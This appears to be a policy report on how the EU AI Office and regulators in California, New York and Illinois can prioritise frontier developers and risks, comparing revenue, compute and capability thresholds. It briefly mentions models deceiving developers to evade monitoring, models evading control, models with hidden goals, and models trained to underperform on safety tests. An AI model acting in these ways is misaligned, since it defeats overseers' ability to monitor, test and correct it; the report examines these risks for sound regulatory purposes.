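# Which frontier AI developers and risks regulators should prioritise when enforcing safety duties

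## The safety duties on frontier developers and the bodies that enforce them

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. It can write software, answer expert scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little help. The few companies that build such models are called frontier developers. They have had safety duties under the European Union's AI Act since August 2025 and under California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

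Small teams enforce these laws. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises frontier developers for the whole EU, had just over 40 people in its AI safety unit shortly before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In September 2026, New York's governor announced the first full-time hire for the state's new AI oversight office, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Teams this small cannot check every risk assessment, test every model and follow up every complaint, so they have to choose which developers and risks to examine first.

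A law's scope is the set of developers and models on which it places duties. A regulator separately sets its enforcement priority, which is the order in which it spends its staff and powers on those within scope. Suppose six large companies fall under New York's law on 1 January 2027. All six must have a published safety framework from that day, but the office may spend its first months on one of them, perhaps because that company has just reported an incident. Bringing a seventh company under the law would give the office more work without helping it decide where to start.

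### The risks that the laws cover

Regulators and developers usually sort severe risks into risk domains, classes of harm that they assess as a unit. Four matter most here:

- Cyber offence is the use of an AI model, or action by a model on its own, to break into, disrupt or damage computer systems.
- Biological misuse is the use of a model to help make or release a pathogen or toxin as a weapon.
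- Loss of control is an AI system acting outside the direction or restraint of the people responsible for it.
- Harmful manipulation is the use of a model to change what people believe or do, on a large scale or where much is at stake, by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses.

The EU covers all four under systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm arising from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

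The three state laws use a narrower term, catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evading the control of its developer or user. Harmful manipulation is not listed separately.

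On a plain reading, the cyber clause excludes attacks carried out under human supervision, however much damage they do. It would therefore not cover a criminal gang that steers a model step by step through a hospital's network. The Commission attaches no such condition to cyber offence. The state laws also exclude information that anyone could find in substantially similar form without an AI model, which mostly affects biology and chemistry.

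### The European Union

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document its model, put a copyright policy in place and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission once they know that they are developing such a model, and must assess and mitigate its systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Article 55 of the Act also requires them to test their models, ensure cybersecurity and report serious incidents without undue delay.

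The Act is worded generally, and a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills in the detail. The Code's safety chapter commits each signatory to a safety framework, which is a written account of how the company assesses and limits severe risks. Most of the relevant providers have signed.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to issue a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers and usually its first enforcement step. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. As a last resort, it can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

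In the year before August 2026, the Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff went through a developer's risk practices with the company. The European Commission describes these as "a first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Staff therefore set priorities long before any fine, when they decide which developer to press and about what.

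### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act applies to developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, and it reserves the heavier duties for "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full statute under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

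The statute requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics. These include how the company decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), and how it manages risk from models it uses internally. The statute prescribes no level of safety, so the company sets its own thresholds. It faces a penalty if it fails to follow its own framework, so promising more exposes it to more potential penalties.

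Each new frontier model also needs a transparency report, in which a large developer summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about any of this, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

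All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk. The statute's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also covers a theft of weights that damages only property.

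The Office of Emergency Services collects the reports. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 itself gives neither body the power to demand access to a model or order it off the market. Its penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law without risking that penalty.

The scope of SB 53 may change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The law does not require developers to undergo audits, but their frameworks must describe their use of outside assessors. In September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to speed up a separate system for independent safety audits of AI models (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee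 AI safety and enforcement*, 2026).

### New York

On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that finalised New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and moved it closer to California's law. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) still describes some of the Act's provisions as a marked departure from that law.

New York and California require frameworks to cover the same ten topics, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two states' framework requirements as identical. Their wording differs slightly, however. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. A New York official may therefore have firmer ground to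 object to a framework that seems too thin.

Incident reports are due much sooner, within 72 hours after a frontier developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The definition of an incident is the same as in the main part of SB 53.

New York also makes large developers register. From 1 January 2027, none of them may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the company's main owners and gives named contacts for official inquiries. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), keeps the register and must publish the names on it, so the public will be able to see which large developers the law covers. DIGIT also receives the incident reports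 and can write further rules. It may consider new reporting requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks. It opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The Attorney General brings court actions and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

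### Illinois

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster points out in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Registration and whistleblower protection apply from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

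The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which legislators passed before final enactment, requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor with experience in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has departed from the requirements and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state within the same period.

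The audit checks compliance, so the auditor need not decide whether the model is safe, and a developer with a modest framework could pass. From 2028 the reports will still help a regulator with few staff to sort developers, because the auditor will have done the first reading at the developer's expense.

The reporting deadline is 72 hours, as in New York, but reports go to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General. The engrossed bill sets no later start date for reporting, which implies that it begins on 1 January 2027. Penalties follow New York's scale, and skipping the audit is itself a violation.

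| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Recipient of reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
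| Main enforcer | AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of global annual turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No | No |

Three percent of turnover is $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue and $600 million for one with $20 billion, while the American caps are the same for both. A state attorney general who wants to change the conduct of a very large developer will have to rely more on publicity and repeated violations than on the size of any one penalty.

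The US federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump announced an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws inconsistent with federal policy, according to Spangler. The Great American AI Act, a proposal in Congress to override state AI laws, was still a discussion draft in November 2026, StateScoop reported.

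### The staff behind the powers

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, gave the EU figure of 40 in reply to a question from a member of the European Parliament. The AI Office then employed more than 140 people in all. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so the Office may find cyber offence easier to examine than biology. If ten developers were in scope, 40 people would allow one person per developer for each of the four risk domains, with nobody left over for management or legal work.

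A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, and the EU's cybersecurity agency supports it. But the Office also has to enforce the AI Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain practices for some AI systems, including those that a model's own developer offers and those inside very large online platforms. It runs separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. These channels can bring in useful leads, but staff have to read the submissions.

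New York is still hiring staff to oversee and enforce the RAISE Act. The oversight office's first full-time member, Marc Gilman, previously led compliance at an AI security company and is now the deputy director in charge of RAISE. The New York Department of Financial Services has advertised for an assistant director for policy to work under the deputy director and, separately, for an assistant director for operations. On 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a second team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, which will lead enforcement of the act and was also still recruiting. StateScoop lists consumer privacy, digital scams, chatbots' responses to suicidal users and the distribution of intimate images among the unit's other subjects, so catastrophic risk will compete for attention with harms that people already complain about.

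In New York, two bodies set priorities in turn. DIGIT decides whether to pass an incident report to the Attorney General, whose unit then decides whether to pursue it. Illinois avoids the first decision by sending reports to both of its own bodies at once.

California and Illinois assigned their existing emergency-management agencies to receive reports, and neither law sets staffing levels. New York and Illinois charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws, but California's SB 53 does not.

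In all three states, the office that receives critical safety incident reports must review those that developers submit, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. Staff must therefore spend time on developers that report incidents, but they can choose whether to examine a developer that reports nothing.

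## The case for starting with the largest developers

The simplest way for a small office to set priorities is to start with the biggest companies. The fullest argument for this is in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which starts by proposing that a frontier AI law should apply to companies because of their own features, such as their research budgets, and should then cover their risky activities as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this entity-based regulation, in contrast to laws that apply to particular models or uses of AI.

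Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a high enough spending threshold to direct the government's scarce staff and expertise to where they are needed most.

### Why the company and not the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's first premise is that much of the danger lies in how a company behaves. A developer might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages its safety systems. Rules about the properties of a model would miss both failures. Such rules could also miss dangers that come from combining models. They imagine a developer whose best model is a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and whose weaker model has that knowledge. Each model might pass its own test even though the two together pose a serious risk.

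Failures inside one company can also spread. If a developer uses a model with harmful hidden goals to train its successors or monitor its computer security, the fault can reach every system that depends on that work.

Regulating a single model is also awkward because commercial systems combine several models with other software, and their abilities depend partly on how much computing power they use while answering. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed the same month, because the bill covered only models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

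Companies also change their models constantly, so a law that requires a disclosure for each new model has to define how much change makes a model new. A law that regulates the company can instead require regular reports on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models the company is training, storing or running. It also avoids giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, which they would have if finding one were what brought them under the law.

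Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates many financial firms as institutions because a lapse in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug law instead regulates individual products, since a drug seldom becomes riskier because of anything its maker does after it leaves the factory.

Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms producing them at five to ten. A high threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance, which could otherwise push the market towards a few large firms. If a safety framework and its paperwork cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but 25% for one with sales of $20 million.

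A regulator with few staff can cover all of a company's models with one inquiry into how it vets its employees or protects its model weights. But this is a reason to examine companies of any size, since a small laboratory can neglect its security too. Size matters only because, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, hardly anyone except the largest developers can build frontier models. The case for starting with those developers weakens as small companies build such models more often.

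### Research spending and revenue

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they would consider counting spending on computing instead, or combining several tests.

Research spending measures the effort that goes into building models, while revenue measures what customers pay, most of which is unrelated to AI at many large companies. A developer also spends money on research before its model exists, but earns revenue only once it has something to sell.

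However, revenue is easier to check because it already appears in a company's accounts, and nobody has to decide which engineers' salaries count as AI research. The sample wording covers work aimed at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company could argue for months about whether a project fits that description.

A company might also split its research budget among subsidiaries to stay under the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat connected firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies.

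### The $500 million line in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million. SB 53 counts the combined gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. It also applies a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so revenue alone never brings a company within the act.

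An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A laboratory with $20 million in sales therefore counts as large if its parent sells $30 billion of other goods. An outside investor's revenue does not count unless the investor has control, and the act does not specify what share of ownership gives control.

In California, the line separates two sets of duties:

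| SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic report on each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on retaliation against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes |
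| Published summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

An employee of a smaller developer can still sue over retaliation. New York also requires only large developers to register and to pay for administering the law.

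### The California Report's advice against such lines

In June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law, an expert group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047 advised against thresholds of this general kind. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), distinguished four things that a threshold could measure: the developer (its headcount, for example), the cost of building a model, the model's performance in tests, and its impact once in use. It concluded that generic developer-level thresholds "seem to be generally undesirable given the current AI landscape".

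Its main reason was that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, and it gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. It added that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount. A test of company size could also cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

The objection about firms in other industries applies much more to a revenue threshold than to one based on AI research spending, since a supermarket chain has large sales but probably a small AI research budget. The DeepSeek objection applies to both, because a company that builds a strong model cheaply can stay under a spending threshold as easily as a revenue threshold. It also challenges the premise that only a few rich firms can reach the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves name DeepSeek among the frontier companies that reproduced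 the methods behind OpenAI's o1.

The legislature adopted a revenue threshold anyway, partly because reducing risk was not its only aim. The California Report advises lawmakers to match the threshold to its purpose, and it accepts a revenue or headcount test where the purpose is to shield start-ups. SB 53's findings include that purpose, which they describe as "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a two-tier scheme that places stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers and keeps minimum duties for everyone who crosses the compute threshold.

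The $500 million threshold resulted from bargaining. An earlier version of the bill set it at $100 million. According to the committee, lawmakers raised it to address opponents' concerns, in a round of amendments that also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

*More on SB 53*, a 2025 newsletter post, argues against this result on the grounds that risk does not depend on revenue, and that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a lean start-up trains it. It also argues that thresholds can discourage firms from growing past them. The post accepts the practical argument that exempting small firms may stop the law from protecting incumbents against new rivals. The legislature conceded part of the criticism, finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation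 may then be necessary.

The $500 million threshold is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford the paperwork. An enforcement office would be wrong to use it to rank developers by risk, because it is little help in identifying the most dangerous ones.

### A rich laboratory, a large retailer and a small fine-tuner

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test would cover a laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors, spends $1.5 billion a year on research and sells almost nothing. Under SB 53, the same laboratory would be a frontier developer once it started training a large enough model, but it would not be a large frontier developer unless an affiliate supplied the revenue. Without that revenue, it would not have to write a safety framework, although it could plainly afford one.

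A laboratory with sales below the threshold does not have to publish the basic report if it keeps its model for internal use, because that report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others. It would then have to report to California only after a critical safety incident, and the state could not fine it for failing to do so. The heavier duties depend on sales in the previous calendar year, so if the laboratory's sales rose from $50 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028, those duties would not begin until January 2029.

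A large company with a weak model raises the opposite problem. Suppose that a retailer with $50 billion in sales trains a model with 10^24 operations, 1% of California's threshold. SB 53 would not apply to it. If the retailer crossed the threshold and still produced a poor model, it would have the same duties as OpenAI. Few companies are likely to be in this position. *More on SB 53* counts about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, but predicts that nearly all of those outside the AI industry will license someone else's model. The greater danger is that an enforcement office working down a list of companies by revenue would examine the retailer early and learn little.

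The hardest case for any test of size is a small firm that takes a strong open model, one whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tunes it, or trains it further for its own purposes. Such a firm might remove the original developer's safeguards for a few thousand dollars, and it would fall far below a threshold of $1 billion in research spending or $500 million in revenue.

SB 53 may not treat the firm as a frontier developer. *More on SB 53* says it does not, because the act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power. A reader of the post replied that the act counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. The definition seems to support the post, since the small firm itself used very little computing power. The answer makes only a modest difference, because even if the reader is right, the firm would owe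 only the lighter duties and face no civil penalty.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that entity-based regulation may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for the risks it would leave out. They think it would still be necessary, because the most advanced developers would continue to pose risks of their own.

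### Combined tests and the power to designate

SB 53 applies its full duties only to companies that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. The compute test excludes a retailer with high revenue but a modest model. Adding a required test can only shorten the list of covered companies, though, so it can't bring in a well-funded laboratory with little revenue. To cover that laboratory, a law needs alternative tests, where meeting either one is enough, for example revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for both ways of combining tests.

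No plausible threshold would catch the small fine-tuner without also catching thousands of harmless firms. A regulator can reach that developer only if it has the discretion to name a particular company or model. The EU has a version of this discretion. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a set threshold, but the California Report notes that the Commission can also consider other evidence, including test results and the number of business users. The Act's scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model below the compute threshold.

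Earlier versions of California's SB 53 included a similar power, which let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the amendments that raised the revenue threshold removed that power. Only the legislature can now change the definitions. The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on them and must consider whether a company can tell before training begins that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favour a revenue threshold over case-by-case designation, which is flexible but hard to predict.

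Discretion also takes staff time. Toner and Fist, who led workshops on defining frontier AI in 2023, describe two ways to design a law. It can start with a narrow definition and use further criteria to bring in more models, or start with a broad definition and let companies exempt themselves by showing that they qualify. Under the narrow design, officials have to find the companies they are missing, while the broad one could produce more exemption requests than a small office can handle.

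California has not settled which companies its AI rules should cover. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, lists this among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, was one of the report's advisers. In December 2026 legislators introduced the ASSURE Act, which would extend the rules to more companies, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

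### Ranking the companies already in scope

A law with a high threshold already excludes most smaller developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Advice to start with a large developer does little to help an official choose among them. Ranking them by total revenue would put Google, Microsoft and Meta ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic because of advertising and software sales.

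A better measure of a developer's size at this stage is how many people and organisations depend on its systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an attack on a system with hundreds of millions of users could cause failures across the economy, even if the model has no catastrophic capability of its own. This is a reason for regulators to check the most widely used systems early for weaknesses that outsiders could exploit. It is a much weaker reason to start with those systems when addressing biological misuse or loss of control, where one skilled user, or one model running inside a laboratory, could cause the harm.

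## The case for starting with the most capable models

A developer's size is a poor guide to the risks of biological misuse and loss of control, so for these risks a regulator has reason to rank models by capability. A small laboratory with a highly capable model would then come before a large company with a weaker one. The main reason, which Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues give in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, is that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not yet seen in existing ones. Starting with the most capable model gives the regulator the best chance of finding such an ability while few people can use it.

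But nobody can test a model before it exists, and good tests take time and skilled staff. Legislators have therefore relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, as a substitute for testing. A compute threshold is a legal cutoff set at a specific amount of training compute.

Pistillo and colleagues list several practical advantages of compute thresholds. Every developer needs compute, can estimate it before training starts, and can let an outsider check the figure afterwards. Because a large training run costs millions of dollars, a threshold also spares universities and small firms. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) judged compute the most suitable measure then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny.

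### Counting the operations

A language model learns its parameters from tokens, which are short pieces of text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. This gives a simple estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, at six operations per parameter per token. That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but only 36% of California's threshold of 10^26. A model of the same size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold.

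The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula gives too high a figure for them unless the developer counts only the active parameters.

The guidelines allow a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Using the guidelines' figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, half of which is achieved), 10,000 chips would take about 84 days to train the model in the example. An official who has a developer's computing bills could use this method to check a figure the developer calculated with the first method.

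The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold.

There is more room for dispute over which operations to count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a standard that differs from the Commission's in several places:

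| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (the main training run) and later fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Having a model write private training data, including samples that the developer throws away | Counts | Counts |
| Training a larger "teacher" model whose outputs train the new one | Does not count | Counts, unless another developer released the teacher freely |
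| Exploratory research that only teaches staff better methods | Does not count | Unclear |
| Fine-tuning solely to make a model refuse criminal requests | Counts | Does not count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Does not count | Counts |

Casper and colleagues would exempt pure safety work so that a developer near the compute threshold has no reason to skip it. They would also require an itemised account that an auditor can check, and add a separate cost threshold. A model that crossed either threshold would fall under the law. With only one threshold, a developer could stay below it through its choice of training data, because human-written data is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot.

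### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model belongs in the AI Act's systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them, but does not treat compute as conclusive.

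A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate before a run begins whether it will cross the threshold. The AI Office could then have about 12 weeks' warning of the model in the example, and could decide before the model exists whether to examine it.

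The developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that its model is not among the most advanced, using actual or forecast test scores and details such as the model's size and training data. Under the guidelines, it cannot argue that safeguards have made the model safe, because a model with safeguards still poses risks that its developer must keep assessing. The duties apply until the Commission decides. If it accepts the developer's argument, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

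The law's standard is a comparison with the most advanced models, so it changes as those models improve. Two developers could train equally capable models two years apart, and only the second might succeed in rebutting the presumption.

The Commission must weigh the criteria reproduced in SpringLex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) before it designates a model that falls below the threshold. They cover the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and compute or a stand-in for it such as cost or energy use. They also cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, its test results, its autonomy and the tools it can use, and its numbers of business and individual users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to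 it. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer of a designated model must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons for the request.

### Pressure to move the line

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, without reopening the AI Act. It had not done so by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text of Article 51.

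Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold a year earlier to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026 an internal Commission note made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

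A safety unit of about 40 people cannot examine tens of models closely. The AI Office can no longer decide where to start just by checking which models have crossed the threshold, though that may once have been enough to identify the few to watch.

### Why compute tracks danger less well than it did

A developer can now produce a capable model without a very large training run of its own by using distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters generates one trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^23 operations. A student with 30 billion parameters then trains on those tokens and nine trillion others, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The Commission's rules count both amounts but not the teacher's own training, so the student's total is 2.6 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the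 EU's threshold.

Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 model as a real example. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, which excluded the cost of training R1, the stronger model V3 had learned from. Their own standard would only partly close this gap, because a developer that distilled a model someone else had released freely would still not count that model's training.

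Companies also make models more capable after pre-training. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had weakened the link between the scale of pre-training and capability. The Commission's guidelines later dealt with part of the problem by counting all further training that improves the model before release, but they do not count the computing power that a finished model uses to answer. A user may get much better results by having a model attempt a task a hundred times and keeping the best one, but this does not change the model's training compute.

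Caputo argued that the AI Office could manage with a loose legal definition as long as a few known companies led the field, because it could watch those companies directly. But if more companies reach the frontier by different routes, an informal list of companies to watch will miss some of them.

Training methods have become more efficient too. If improvements halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, an ability that took 4 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would take 10^25 in 2028, and a new model with that ability would no longer exceed the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more companies cross the threshold with ordinary models. A fixed threshold can therefore miss some dangerous models while covering harmless ones. Raising it, as France and Germany wanted, would exclude more of the harmless models but also miss more of the dangerous ones.

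Finally, compute measures how much training a model received, but not what the developer trained it on. The European Commission's guidelines exclude a model that can only forecast weather or play chess, even if it was trained with 10^24 operations, because it cannot do a wide range of tasks. The same reasoning would exclude a model that could only design viruses from genetic data. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises one-dimensional thresholds more generally as a departure from the AI Act's original technologically neutral approach.

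Someone could also fine-tune a general model on dangerous material. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the EU's threshold for a new model. A small fine-tuner exempt under a revenue test would also be exempt under this compute test.

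### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold is based directly on what a model can do, such as giving a novice real help with a dangerous task. Testers might have a model try to break into a practice computer network, or compare how well people complete part of a laboratory procedure with and without its help. They then compare the result with a level fixed in advance.

Such tests measure the danger most directly, but a developer can influence the result. It might test the model without the tools a criminal would give it, stop each attempt early, or train the model to do badly on the kinds of questions testers ask. A regulator that relies on the developer's own scores will miss much of this. The AI Office can demand access and run its own tests, but that takes far more staff time than reading a compute figure.

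Measuring models' general ability takes fewer resources. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, designed a method for deciding which models have high-impact capabilities under the AI Act. It combines scores from existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into one number. A statistical technique finds the main pattern in how models' scores differ and weights each test accordingly. The regulator chooses a reference model, and any model that reaches its level counts as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the method every six months under the supervision of an expert group, with measures to stop companies from deliberately making their models underperform.

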